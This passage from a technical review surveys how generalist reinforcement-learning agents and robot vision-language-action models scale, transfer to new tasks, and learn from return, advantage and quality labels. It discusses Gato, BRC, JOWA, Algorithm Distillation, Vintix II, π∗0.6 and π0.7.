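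Reed and colleagues suggest that a larger Gato might close the gap. Or Gato may have needed more practice at Atari, since these 51 games made up only 9.5% of its training. But that is still about 50 billion tokens, enough for about 40 passes through the Atari recordings. Limited capacity or interference from other tasks therefore seems more likely than a lack of practice, although Reed and colleagues don't say how long they trained the specialist.

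Learning several tasks together can also improve performance. In *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025) trained BRC, a temporal-difference agent that learns by acting in its environment, on three humanoid tasks, then added three and later six more tasks with similar bodies. Scores on the original three rose as the number of tasks grew, most clearly for the largest networks. On a harder set of 20 humanoid tasks, the shared network matched the best specialists with one-fortieth as many training updates.

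BRC's tasks are more alike than Gato's, which may explain why sharing one network across tasks helped BRC but hurt Gato. Learning to balance on two legs helps with both walking and running, but not with playing *Breakout*. BRC also trains on every task in parallel, so the shared network collects more total experience than any specialist does.

### Value learning at a billion parameters

BRC scales temporal-difference learning far beyond the sizes at which CQL had failed. Much like Scaled Q-learning, it uses a large network that keeps its internal signals within a stable range and predicts probabilities over possible values. It replaces Scaled Q-learning's separate output layers with a short numerical code learned for each task. The large network accounts for about 60% of the improvement.

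Nauman and colleagues tested BRC on 283 tasks, including robot control and 26 Atari games, training separate networks for groups of up to 85 tasks. On one set of humanoid tasks, single-task networks stopped improving at about 64 million parameters, while multi-task networks were still improving beyond 250 million. On 80 robot-control tasks, BRC learned more efficiently as it grew, up to a billion parameters. In larger networks, updates that helped one task were also less likely to harm another.

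These results depend on live practice. When Nauman and colleagues trained BRC on recordings alone, with an added behavior-cloning objective, it did slightly worse than TD-MPC2, an agent that learns a world model. The version with live practice scored nearly 20% higher than the offline version. The billion-parameter network needed about a hundredth as much data to match TD-MPC2, but it had the advantage of choosing its own actions and learning from the results. Offline learning therefore remains difficult for large value-based agents, even with much better networks than Lee and colleagues used for CQL.

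*Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control* introduces Newt, a successor to TD-MPC2 that uses one network for a larger set of tasks. The paper also introduces a benchmark of 200 tasks, each with a written instruction. Newt learns first from demonstrations and then by practicing all the tasks together. It builds a world model and uses it to plan.

However, planning may not be necessary. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares Newt with MR.Q, a temporal-difference agent that also learns to predict rewards, the end of an episode and its own next internal description of the scene. MR.Q uses these predictions only to improve what the network learns, not to plan. Across the benchmark's ten domains, it matched or beat Newt after 10 million training steps, and it stayed ahead in runs of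 up to 50 million. Earlier tests on this benchmark ran for 100 million steps, so Newt might still catch up with more training.

Obando-Ceron and colleagues tested whether predictions help larger networks in particular by adding them to PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, at four network sizes on two simulated bodies. Larger networks brought little or no improvement without predictions, and adding predictions raised PPO's score at every size. This fits JOWA's results, where the score fell sharply without the prediction loss.

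But predictions don't fully explain MR.Q's lead over Newt. Obando-Ceron and colleagues also tested a simpler temporal-difference agent that made no predictions and read the sensor data and instructions directly. It matched or beat Newt in all four domains they tried, and MR.Q beat this simpler agent in three of them. Newt may therefore trail more because it learns slowly early in training than because it lacks any one feature.

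JOWA gained 28 points from planning, while MR.Q did well without it, possibly because MR.Q can correct its estimates through practice. JOWA learns only from recordings, so it has to simulate a move to catch an error before playing. The tasks also differ, and nobody has yet tested this explanation by training the same agent with and without practice.

*Mixture-of-World Models*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, reports that a single world model struggles to predict visual tasks that look and behave very differently. Their method therefore divides the work among specialized modules.

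As of late 2026, the evidence for scaling is stronger for temporal-difference learning than for return conditioning when an agent can practice. The two methods are closer when an agent has only recordings, and the quality of those recordings matters a great deal. There is still no direct test at the larger sizes, because Nauman and colleagues didn't include a return-conditioned agent in their comparisons.

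BRC, Newt and MR.Q take the task as an input, but a user can't specify how well they should perform it. Their training favors high reward on every task. The size experiments give no reason to think that an agent needs a decision transformer's adjustable target to become more general.

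## Does training on many games and tasks help with a new one?

Earlier training could help a generalist agent with a new task in several ways. The agent might need less further training than an untrained network would. It might learn the task from recordings or rewards in its context, with its weights unchanged. Or it might do the task straight away, with no examples.

There is good evidence that pretraining on earlier tasks often helps an agent learn a new one faster. Agents can also learn a new task from context if it resembles the tasks they trained on. Few experiments have tested agents on an entirely new game with no examples, and several agents can't be tested this way because of their design. Return conditioning isn't necessary for transfer, since agents that take no target return have transferred at least as well.

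### Nine hours of a new game

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the Multi-Game Decision Transformer on each of their five held-out Atari games, using 1% of DQN's recordings of that game. That is about 500,000 steps, or nine hours of play, according to their appendix, although the figure in the main text is a million steps. They sampled evenly from all of DQN's training, so the recordings included poor play.

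They compared the decision transformer with four other agents that had pretrained on the same 41 games in different ways:

- Conservative Q-learning (CQL) learned the value of each move.
- Contrastive predictive coding (CPC) learned to tell which screen came next from among unrelated screens.
- BERT, a method borrowed from language models, learned to fill in hidden parts of a recording.
- Attentive contrastive learning (ACL) did the same and also predicted hidden actions.

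CPC, BERT and ACL mainly provide a useful description of the screen, so the team used behavior cloning to teach those agents the new game. The decision transformer did best in all five games. After fine-tuning, its larger versions also did better than its smaller ones, while the larger CQL networks did much worse.

Every pretrained agent beat a CQL network that had learned only from the new game's recordings. This comparison isolates the benefit of pretraining for CQL, because both networks used the same method. The decision transformer's lead could also come from the transformer or the training method, because Lee and colleagues report no decision transformer trained from scratch on the new games. They also didn't fine-tune their behavior-cloning transformer, so the results don't show whether the target return mattered. The decision transformer also used 256 examples in each fine-tuning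 update, while CQL used 32.

In *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales and Generalizes*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues used a better control to test *Scaled Q-learning*, the improved version of CQL. They fine-tuned the pretrained agent on the same five games, again with 1% of the recordings, and compared it with an identical network trained from scratch. Pretraining raised the average score by 45%. The pretrained agent also scored 82% higher on average than the other methods, which included the decision transformer.

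For each new game, they kept only the part of the network that processes images and gave the later layers random starting weights. This erased anything the later layers had learned about which moves tend to be valuable, so the 45% gain came from better processing of the screen.

### Learning a new game by playing it

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues also trained the pretrained network further on modified versions of three games it had already trained on. In the new *Breakout*, the bricks are invisible unless the ball has recently hit one. *Freeway* has more and faster traffic, and *Hero* starts at level five. The pretrained agent did much better than the same network trained from scratch. It also beat a DQN agent that had trained on these versions for about 16 times as long, though with only two runs per game.

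Learning an entirely new game, *Space Invaders*, by playing it didn't work well with any of the pretrained networks the researchers tried. They suspect the networks hadn't learned how to explore. Recordings of a new game show where some of the points are, but an agent that learns by playing has to find them itself.

### Five minutes of a new game

Cheng and colleagues tested transfer with far less data. They pretrained JOWA, their agent with a learned simulator, on 15 games, then gave it 5,000 steps, or about five and a half minutes of play, from each of five new games: *Gravitar*, *Ms. Pac-Man*, *Pong*, *Robotank* and *Yars' Revenge*. The steps came from the last fifth of DQN's training, when DQN played well.

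The scores below are scaled so that random play is 0% and DQN is 100%. With five games, the interquartile mean is the average of the middle three scores.

| Agent | Interquartile mean (% of DQN) |
|---|---|
| JOWA | 64.7 |
| FICC, which also learns a world model | 57.5 |
| Elastic Decision Transformer | 38.0 |
| Multi-Game Decision Transformer | 37.7 |
| Scaled Q-learning | 35.5 |
| Behavior cloning | 20.5 |
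| JOWA without pretraining | 18.1 |

The gap between 64.7% and 18.1% is strong evidence that pretraining helps, because both agents have the same network and the one without pretraining received ten times as many updates on the new game. The benefit varies widely between games. In *Yars' Revenge*, pretraining raised JOWA's score from 23% to 96%. In *Pong*, JOWA reached 73% without pretraining, almost as much as the pretrained decision transformer's 76%, so a good *Pong* score is weak evidence of transfer.

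JOWA's lead over the decision transformer is harder to interpret because it could come from learning values, from having a simulator, or both. JOWA plans with its simulator while playing, and during fine-tuning it also extends the real recordings with simulated steps. Cheng and colleagues also report each agent's best score at any point in fine-tuning. Finding the best version requires testing in the game, so the scores overstate what an agent can learn from five minutes of recordings alone.

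Scaled Q-learning did slightly worse than the decision transformer here, although it did better in the test with nine hours of data. Cheng and colleagues note that scaled Q-learning has to relearn its output layers for every new game, which takes a lot of data. This probably explains the reversal, but the two tests also used different games and recordings of different quality.

### Gato's four new tasks

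Reed and colleagues tested which kinds of pretraining data help with a new task. They held back four tasks and pretrained versions of a 364-million-parameter Gato on all the remaining data, on data from the new task's domain, or on text and images alone. They then fine-tuned each version on a small number of demonstrations and compared it with a network without pretraining.

| New task | All data | Same domain only | Text and images only |
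|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | Best | Second best | No benefit |
| Assembling parts with a simulated arm | Best | Close second | Worse than no pretraining |
| Collecting apples in a 3D world | Near the maximum score | Near the maximum score | Some benefit |
| Atari *Boxing* | No benefit | No benefit | No benefit |

This is a better test of breadth than the Atari comparisons, because the network and the fine-tuning stay the same while the pretraining data changes. Most of the benefit seems to come from related tasks, and unrelated ones add some benefit in two of the four cases. Photographs and captions may have helped with the apple task because its 3D world looks fairly natural. The cart and simulated arm tasks involve no images, so the network had less to reuse.

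In *Boxing*, the network with random starting weights seemed to do better than every pretrained version, even the one pretrained on other Atari games. Reed and colleagues suggest that this is because the game looks too different from the rest of the data. The result is consistent with the gains that Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues found, because they averaged over five games, and several of those were mazes or shooting games like the ones in the training set. Pretraining could also raise the average while hurting performance in one of the games.

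### Stacking blue on green

Reed and colleagues tested transfer by fine-tuning Gato on a new task for a real robot arm. All of Gato's robot recordings showed the arm stacking a red block on a blue one. The new task was to stack blue on green, with block shapes that weren't in the pretraining data. A person guided the arm through 500 demonstrations, which took two hours and 45 minutes. After fine-tuning on them, Gato succeeded 60% of the time.

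A behavior-cloning policy trained from scratch on the new task succeeded in 1 of 200 attempts (0.5%). It usually moved toward the blue block and sometimes placed it on the green one, but almost never completed a stable stack.

This shows that earlier experience helped, but it doesn't show that experience of Atari or captions did. Gato had already seen more than 15,000 real episodes of stacking and 387,000 simulated ones, and most of the skill of stacking red on blue carries over to blue on green. The team also improved Gato's result by mixing in simulated demonstrations of the new task, and they don't say whether the other policy received them. A network pretrained only on stacking would have been a more informative comparison. In the earlier test with unfamiliar block shapes, for which Gato needed no fine-tuning, a policy trained only for stacking did about as well.

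Larger versions of Gato also needed fewer new episodes to adapt in a simulated version of the earlier stacking test, and the 79-million-parameter version did clearly worse than the others. With only one episode, however, the 364-million-parameter version overfitted and its performance dropped.

### Is the target return responsible?

Gato's main model, Scaled Q-learning and JOWA don't use a target return, so return conditioning can't explain how they transfer. It might still make pretraining more useful for a policy that imitates recordings. The closest test is in Cheng and colleagues' results on new games, where the return-conditioned decision transformer scored 37.7%. Behavior cloning scored 20.5%, barely more than JOWA without pretraining.

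But the decision transformer was already well ahead on the games both agents had trained on, so it may be a better player rather than better at transferring what it has learned. It was also a larger network and processed the screen differently. A fair test would fine-tune two identical transformers, one with return labels and one without, and compare each with a copy that had no pretraining.

### Learning from trial and error in context

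Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, wanted an agent that improves at a new task without fine-tuning, which would change its weights. Their method, Algorithm Distillation, trains a transformer on records of other agents learning.

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent starts a task by playing more or less at random and gradually improves. The program saves everything it does, and repeats this for many tasks. The transformer then learns to predict the next action from a stretch of history that covers several episodes:

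P(action | observation, earlier observations, actions and rewards)

The recorded agent keeps improving, so an accurate prediction of its next move is usually slightly better than the play in the episodes already in the transformer's context. In a new task, the context fills with the transformer's own episodes. The transformer predicts slightly better moves and plays them, and the better episode is then added to its context.

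In one test, the agent moves around a dark room laid out as a nine-by-nine grid. It knows its own position but can't see the goal, which is in a different place in each task. It earns a point for every move it spends at the goal. Each episode lasts 20 moves and starts from the center, so searching the whole room takes at least four episodes. Once the agent knows where the goal is, it can always get there within eight moves. The transformer learned to search, remember where it had earned points and return there.

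A harder version hides a key and a door, which gives 6,561 possible combinations of locations. The transformer was trained on fewer than 2,000 of them but played almost perfectly on a mostly new selection. It also improved in fewer steps than the agents whose learning it had copied. One way to achieve this is to keep only every tenth episode of a learning history, which makes improvement look ten times as fast.

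As a control, Laskin and colleagues trained a transformer of the same design only on expert play. It failed to explore and learn in most of the tests. When they started both transformers with recordings of mediocre play, the expert-trained one stayed at about that level, while the other improved until it was nearly perfect. The training records therefore have to include an agent getting better, as well as the rewards it received.

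The Multi-Game Decision Transformer learned from similar records, which covered DQN's whole training, but its context held only four steps. Algorithm Distillation worked well when its context held two to four episodes. An Atari episode lasts roughly 1,250 steps by Cheng and colleagues' count. At 39 tokens a step, two episodes would fill about 97,500 tokens, more than 600 times the Multi-Game Decision Transformer's context.

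### A reward is not a request

A target return specifies the total reward an episode should end with. It is set outside the game before the agent acts, and it can be wrong. A reward, by contrast, is evidence about the task because the game gives it in response to the agent's actions.

In the cave where either the chest or the lamp is worth nine points, a target of ten doesn't indicate which. An agent that learns from rewards can open the chest, see that it earned nothing, and go to the lamp in the next episode. But it has to use an episode to find out, and it needs to keep the failed attempt in its context.

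Using rewards instead of a target return also avoids some problems. The user doesn't have to know what a good score is, and the agent isn't given a target that it might reach only by luck. But the user can't choose how well the agent plays. Algorithm Distillation has no input for requesting a mediocre score, because its training teaches it to keep improving.

### Predicting the best action

Learning histories are long, and much of each one shows slow progress. *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) proposed a more direct method, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which learns to predict the best action from the current situation and a set of past interactions from the same task. During training, someone who knows the task provides the correct action.

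The transformer doesn't know the task, so it has to average over the possibilities:

P(action | situation, context) = Σ P(task | context) × P(action is best | situation, task)

Suppose a prize is always behind one of two doors, and in half the training tasks it was behind the left one. With an empty context, the transformer gives each door a probability of 50% and picks one at random. If it picks left and finds nothing, the context rules out the left door, and the probability of going right rises to 100%. The agent explores when it is uncertain and stops when it has enough evidence, although it was trained only to predict answers. This strategy is called posterior sampling.

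Lee, Xie and colleagues found that the transformer explored when it could play and was cautious when it had only a fixed set of recordings. They also proved that it can learn a new task faster than the algorithms that produced its training data. But the problems were comparatively simple, and it was unclear whether the method would work across many kinds of task.

### Vintix II on 46 new tasks

*Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026) trained a 928-million-parameter Decision-Pretrained Transformer on 209 tasks from ten domains, including robot hands, driving and building heating. It held back another 46 tasks from the same domains.

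To get recordings of varied quality, the researchers added different amounts of noise to a skilled demonstrator's actions. They labeled each situation with the action the demonstrator would have chosen. The transformer reads up to about 4,000 past steps in random order, since it needs the content of those steps but not their order.

Vintix II also changes how the network produces actions, using a technique called flow matching. The network starts from random numbers and adjusts them in several small steps until they form an action. Different starting numbers can lead to different good actions, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. A network that predicts a single average action might steer straight into the obstacle.

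With 2,500 steps of demonstration in its context, Vintix II reached 102% of the demonstrator's performance on new tasks in driving, 100% in a set of control problems, 92% in one of the building simulators and 78% in another energy-management domain. On five new robot-arm tasks, it scored 8.2% higher than REGENT, the agent that retrieves similar moments from demonstrations. That comparison is rough because REGENT's scores come from its own paper, which used different demonstrators and a different arrangement of goals.

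The clearest improvement is over the first Vintix, which used Algorithm Distillation. Polubarov and colleagues report gains of 63% on the new robot-arm tasks, 17% with robot hands and 4% with simulated bodies, although the older agent had twice as many demonstration steps in its context. The newer agent also trained on over three times as much data, so the change of method may not explain all of the improvement.

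Vintix II can also start with an empty context and learn from the rewards of its own play. On the new tasks in eight of the ten domains, it did about as well this way as with demonstrations. It did worse with the robot arm and robot hands, where an agent has little chance of guessing what an unfamiliar task is.

These results may mean that the agent learns quickly from rewards, or that the new tasks are so similar to the old ones that it has little to learn. Some of the new tasks are old ones with altered physical parameters. In seven of the ten domains, increasing the demonstration from 500 steps to 4,000 made little difference, which suggests that the agent needed little information about the task. Hiding the rewards from the same network, or clearing its context after every step, would show how much it learns during play.

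Polubarov and colleagues examined how the context affects the agent's choices. They drew 100 actions for the same situation with 0, 10, 100 and 500 steps of demonstration, and the actions became more alike as the context grew. Posterior sampling would produce this pattern, but so would imitation, because the context contained only expert play.

The Vintix II paper acknowledges that its agent is weaker at exploring than at using what it has been shown. Self-delusion, where an agent mistakes its own actions for evidence about the task, might contribute. In training, the actions in the context come from a noisy demonstrator who knows the task, so they are evidence about the task. When the agent starts without a demonstration, the context contains its own guesses, and it may give them too much weight. Algorithm Distillation should have less of this problem, since the agents it learns from didn't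 know the task at the start either.

### Playing with no examples

Several of these agents can't attempt an entirely new kind of task without further training. Scaled Q-learning needs a new output layer for each game, and JOWA needs a new task code. Vintix II has separate input and output layers for each group of tasks with the same sensors and controls, so it can attempt a new task within a group but not one with a new set of sensors and controls.

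The Multi-Game Decision Transformer could forecast returns for a new Atari game and try to play it, because every Atari game uses the same screen format and joystick. But Lee, Nachum and colleagues report scores on the held-out games only after fine-tuning, and they say it remains unclear whether the agent can adapt with no examples. The agent would also choose its target returns from its own forecast, which could be badly wrong in a game it has never seen.

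A written instruction can specify what an agent should do in a new game, but the agent must have learned the necessary skills elsewhere. For example, GEA could pick up named objects in unfamiliar houses, but it had practiced the same task in other houses.

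## How do robot models learn from labels of good and bad performance?

A robot folding laundry has no score like the one in a video game, so engineers have to create a measure of performance before they can condition a policy on it. The company Physical Intelligence has done this in two ways. For its π∗0.6 model, released in November 2025, a second network estimates whether each recorded action helped, and the robot model is trained with "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" in its prompt. Its π0.7 model, released in April 2026, learns from labels for speed, quality and mistakes. With both models, the user specifies the labels for good performance when running the robot.

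Both are vision-language-action models (VLAs), networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Engineers usually train VLAs by behavior cloning, which teaches them to imitate human demonstrations. A robot trained this way tends to be no better than its demonstrators, and it can't learn from its own failures.

### From episodes to labels

*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called RECAP, in which a person labels each episode a success or a failure. The program turns this label into a reward by subtracting one point for each step until the robot succeeds, or a large penalty if it fails. At any step of a successful episode, the return is therefore minus the number of steps remaining.

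To teach the robot a task, the team first fine-tunes the pretrained VLA on demonstrations. It then runs one or more rounds of practice:

1. The robot attempts the task many times. In some attempts, a human operator takes over to correct a mistake.
2. A value network learns to predict the return from the camera images and the instruction.
3. The program uses these predictions to estimate the advantage of every recorded action.
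4. Actions above a threshold get the label "positive" and the rest get "negative". Human corrections always count as positive.
5. The VLA learns to predict all the recorded actions, good and bad, with the labels in its prompt. The program leaves out the label 30% of the time.

The advantage in step 3 looks 50 steps ahead, or one second at the robot's 50 commands a second:

advantage = rewards over the next 50 steps + V(50 steps later) − V(now)

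V is the value network's prediction, counted here in seconds for simplicity. Suppose the network predicts that the task will take 40 more seconds. If it predicts 37 a second later, the advantage is −1 − 37 + 40 = 2, because the robot made three seconds of progress in one. If the robot instead fumbles a sleeve and the prediction rises to 45, the advantage is −1 − 45 + 40 = −6.

The threshold controls how selective the label is. Amin and colleagues usually set it so that about 40% of the practice data counted as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the demonstrations were reliable but slow, they lowered that share to 10%.

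In 2019, Kumar, Peng and Levine also found that advantage worked better than return as a label, but they needed temporal-difference learning to calculate advantage. RECAP's value network instead learns directly from the recorded returns, which it sorts into 201 bins. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that this estimator is less optimal than one that learns the value of each action from other policies' data, but found it simple and very reliable.

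### Why asking for "positive" should help

Let π(a|o) be the probability of action a after observation o in the recordings, and let I mark an action with an advantage above the threshold. One way to improve the policy is to give more weight to actions that are likely to earn the label:

improved policy ∝ π(a|o) × P(I|a,o)^β

The exponent β sets the strength of the preference. By Bayes' rule,

P(I|a,o) = π(a|I,o) × P(I|o) / π(a|o).

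P(I|o) is the same for every action, so it drops out when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. That leaves

improved policy ∝ π(a|o) × [π(a|I,o) / π(a|o)]^β.

The VLA has learned both probabilities in the brackets because its training included the label only some of the time. With β = 1, the two π(a|o) terms cancel and leave π(a|I,o), so the user only has to put "Advantage: positive" in the prompt.

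In the cave game, a larger β makes the figure turn right more often. The recorded players turned right 40% of the time overall and 80% of the time in episodes where they scored ten points. If I marks a ten-point episode, the ratio in the brackets is 2 for right and 1/3 for left. With β = 2, the weights are 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for right and 0.6 × 1/9 = 0.07 for left, so the figure turns right 96% of the time.

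The derivation builds on *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025), which proves that a policy never gets worse on average if each action's probability is multiplied by a weight that is never negative and never falls as the advantage rises. The proof uses Chebyshev's sum inequality. When two quantities rise together, the average of their product is at least the product of their averages. Here the two quantities are an action's value and its weight. In the cave, right turns average 6.4 points and left turns 1.9, and the recorded players average 3.7 at the fork. Turning right 80% of the time raises this to 5.5. If reweighting doesn't lower the expected value in any situation, it can't lower the total return either.

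The proof assumes exact advantages, and it guarantees improvement only over the policy that produced the recordings. In RECAP, that policy is a mixture of human operators and earlier versions of the robot's policy. The new policy could improve on the mixture as a whole and still be worse than its best member.

Frans and colleagues apply the formula through guidance, a technique from image generation. Their networks, like π∗0.6, build each movement from random noise in several small steps. At every step, the program combines the directions that the network predicts with and without the label:

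direction = unlabeled + β × (labeled − unlabeled)

In theory, β should make no difference when the label is exactly 0 or 1, since raising either to a positive power leaves it unchanged. In practice, increasing β often helped, probably because the networks learn the label imperfectly. Guidance can also be applied to policies that take a destination as input, without a value network. With β = 3, the success rate of these policies rose from 4% to 30% in one giant maze and from 13% to 37% at moving a cube using camera images, but fell from 46% to 41% in another maze. All the tests were in simulation.

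Amin and colleagues rely mainly on the threshold instead, because a very high β pushed the robot toward extreme, overly aggressive movements. They use β = 1 by default and values between 1.5 and 2.5 where stronger guidance is useful.

### Less reward for luck

An exact advantage label corrects the two errors that return conditioning made in the earlier examples. In the cave, only turning right has a positive advantage, so conditioning on "positive" makes the figure turn right every time, no matter how rarely the recorded players did. It also makes the figure avoid the gamble that wins ten points one time in five, because even the winning bets had a negative expected advantage.

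A robot's labels come from noisy estimates, and how much they reflect luck depends on how the program calculates them. Suppose a robot has recordings of 50 attempts at picking up a coffee filter with a firm grip and 50 with a quick grip. The firm grip always leads to a finished coffee in 60 seconds. The quick grip takes 40 seconds four times in five, but the rest of the time the robot drops the filter, which counts as 200 seconds. The quick grip therefore averages 72 seconds, and all the attempts together average 66.

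| Grip | Attempts | Advantage from the actual result | Advantage from the expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick, filter held | 40 | +26 | −6 |
| Quick, filter dropped | 10 | −134 | −6 |
| Firm | 50 | +6 | +6 |

With labels based on expected results, the robot always uses the firm grip when asked for "positive" and averages 60 seconds. With labels based on actual results and a threshold of zero, 40 of the 90 positive examples are lucky quick grips, so the robot uses the quick grip 44% of the time and averages 65 seconds, hardly better than cloning. Raising the threshold to 10 makes matters worse, because only the lucky quick grips pass and the robot always uses the risky quick grip.

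RECAP uses both kinds of label. During pretraining, it subtracts the predicted return from the return the episode earned, so luck in the rest of the episode affects the label. Amin and colleagues chose this version because it needs only one prediction per example, and they found it worked well with large amounts of varied data. During practice on a specific task, RECAP uses the actual result of only the next second and a prediction for the rest. If the robot is still holding the filter after that second, the value network can't predict whether it will fall later, so it gives the average, 71 more seconds. The advantage is then −1 − 71 + 66 = −6, as it should be. Luck within that second still affects the label, and the value network must distinguish the two grips from the camera images.

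Looking ahead also helps with stitching. In the earlier example, some players had reached the chest from the crossroads, so the value network would rate the crossroads above the main entrance. Steps toward the crossroads would then get a positive label.

### Laundry, espresso and boxes

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on two-armed robots. They measured the success rate and the throughput, which is the number of successful completions per hour. The table compares the final policy with the one that had learned from labeled pretraining and demonstrations but had not yet practiced:

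| Task | Time limit | Practice attempts | Attempts with corrections | Change after practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | 300 per round, two rounds | None | Throughput up 50% |
| Folding varied laundry | 500 s | 450 | 287 | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Making a double espresso | 200 s | 414 | 429 | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
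| Assembling boxes | 600 s | 600 per round, two rounds | 360 per round | Throughput doubled |

The final success rates were near or above 90% on every task except varied laundry, which the team scored on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours straight and assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging. Box throughput fell after the first round of relabeling and doubled only after the second, so one round doesn't always help.

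In a smaller test, the team tried to stop the robot from folding a T-shirt with the collar facing down, which the earlier policy often did. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot folded it correctly 97% of the time. According to the main text, the improvement came from practice alone, without human corrections, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes for this test. The T-shirts and shorts task is therefore better evidence that a robot can improve without human corrections.

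Amin and colleagues also compared RECAP with two other ways of using the value network, on the same practice data:

- Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method, directly raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others.
- Advantage-weighted regression copies the recorded actions but gives more weight to those with a higher advantage.

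PPO and weighted regression both had far lower throughput than RECAP on the T-shirts and shorts task. PPO needed very small policy changes to remain stable, and it performed poorly. Weighted regression reached a reasonable success rate, but the robot worked slowly.

The comparison favors RECAP in that it started from π∗0.6, while the other two methods started from π0.6, an earlier model pretrained without advantage labels. PPO is also designed to collect new data after every small update, which was impractical with real robots. The test shows that labels work well with a fixed batch of recordings, but not how much of the improvement came from the labels and how much from the extra practice data.

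### Labels that people can read

Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, replaced the single advantage label with a more detailed prompt. Their model has about five billion parameters and controls several kinds of robot. Besides the task, the prompt can include:

- the length of the episode, rounded to the nearest 500 steps
- a quality score from 1 to 5
- whether the robot makes a mistake in the current part of the episode
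- the next small step in words, such as "open the fridge door"
- subgoal images, which show how the scene should look a few seconds later

People supply the quality scores and mark the mistakes. During training, the subgoal images are mostly real frames from later in the episode. When the robot is working, a separate model generates them at least every four seconds. The training program randomly leaves out parts of the prompt, so the user doesn't have to fill in all of them.

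The speed label is close to a target return. RECAP's reward subtracts one point for each step, so the return of a successful episode is the negative of its length. Because π0.7's speed label uses the actual length, lucky episodes again get good labels. For example, an episode in which the robot hurried and happened not to drop anything gets a good speed label and probably a good quality score too.

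Ai and colleagues may limit this problem by requesting a length that only 15% of recorded episodes beat. This target is ambitious, but the recordings contain many examples of it, unlike some of the targets that the Multi-Game Decision Transformer sampled. They always request a quality of 5 and no mistakes, and often use guidance to strengthen those requests. Their results therefore don't show whether the robot would follow a request for slow or careless work.

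### Adding worse data

If quality labels work, a robot should be able to learn from poor demonstrations without copying them. Ai and colleagues tested this on folding T-shirts and shorts. They ranked the human demonstrations by speed and fold quality, then trained models from scratch on the best 30%, 50% and 80%, and on the full set. For each set, they trained one model with speed, quality and mistake labels and one without.

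The model trained with labels kept improving as the dataset grew, even though the average quality of the data fell, while extra data could make the model trained without labels worse. This fits the earlier Atari result, in which return conditioning did better with all the recordings than with the best tenth. This comparison also isolates the effect of the labels better, because the two models in each pair learned from identical demonstrations. But it covers only one task, and the larger datasets were also more varied, so it can't show whether the amount of data or the variety helped the labeled model.

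π0.7 also trained on many episodes recorded while the company tested earlier models, including attempts by the π∗0.6 specialists. Removing either the labels or these episodes lowered performance on all the tasks from the RECAP experiments, especially throughput.

### One model against the specialists

RECAP produces a separate specialist for each task. A single π0.7 model performed about as well as these specialists on laundry, espresso and boxes without task-specific fine-tuning, and its throughput was higher on varied laundry and boxes. On other tasks, such as peeling vegetables and replacing a trash bag, it came close to the performance of models fine-tuned on demonstrations of those tasks.

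The specialists are still needed, because π0.7 learned partly from their recordings. In effect, reinforcement learning produced better ways to do each task, and supervised learning then combined them in one network. Being a generalist lowered Gato's performance on Atari. π0.7 shows no such loss, although its robot tasks have much more in common with one another than Gato's tasks did.

π0.7 was also better at following instructions that went against its training data. In the recordings, robots clearing a table always put trash in the trash bin and dishes in a separate bin. When told to do the reverse, earlier models struggled, while π0.7 could often comply. Another test asked it to move food from a microwave to a fridge, although the recordings showed only the opposite direction. Here it needed the subgoal images to succeed.

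### Folding shirts with unfamiliar arms

Ai and colleagues next tested whether π0.7 could fold laundry with a robot they had never recorded doing so. Most of the laundry recordings came from small, light arms. The test robot had two UR5e arms, which are longer and much heavier.

π0.7 folded shirts successfully 80% of the time and completed 85.6% of the task on average. For comparison, the team asked ten of its most experienced operators to fold shirts by remote control with the same arms, which none of them had used for this task. They succeeded 80.6% of the time and completed 90.9% of the task. The model also changed its technique. Operators of the small robot usually tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table, but π0.7 grasped it from straight above, which suits the larger arms better.

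Generated subgoal images improved the results significantly, perhaps because they showed plausible grasps for the new arms. Ai and colleagues didn't repeat this test without the quality labels, so the results aren't evidence that the labels help with transfer.

Success rates were generally 60–80% on new tasks and new combinations of task and robot, compared with over 90% on many familiar tasks. The team warns that it can't be sure which tasks are really new because its dataset is so large. But removing the most varied 20% of the robot data hurt performance on new short tasks much more than removing a random 20%.

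### Learning to recover

RECAP labels individual actions by their consequences, while π0.7 mainly labels whole episodes. *RePO-VLA* (Liufu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the moment when a failing robot starts to recover. If a robot misses a cup and then picks it up, a policy trained to copy the episode may learn the miss as part of the procedure.

Their method first trains the policy on the recovery alone, cut off from the mistake that preceded it. In a second stage, the policy sees the whole episode with a value label for every moment. Successful actions and recoveries get 1, and the actions that led to the mistake get 0. Episodes that fail completely get

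label = estimated progress × (1 − t/T)³,

where t is the current step and T is the episode's length. If the estimated progress is 0.8, the label starts at 0.8 and falls to 0.1 halfway through. The policy can therefore learn a sensible approach from a failed attempt without learning to imitate its end. At run time, the prompt always contains the value 1.

In tests that deliberately disrupted the robot, average success was 75%, compared with 20% for policies that imitate demonstrations. The additional recordings of recoveries therefore contributed to the gain along with the labels. Liufu and colleagues didn't compare their method directly with RECAP and don't claim it is better.

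### Finding new ways to do a task

A robot model can use labels only to select from recorded behavior. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that RECAP explores little, relying on random variation in the policy and on human corrections to find new solutions.

In *ExToken*, Kong, Qing and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning makes a robot's attempts increasingly alike. In simulation, they collected 1,024 attempts per round and kept only the 512 most varied. Training on these worked as well as using all 1,024, and much better than training on 512 ordinary attempts.

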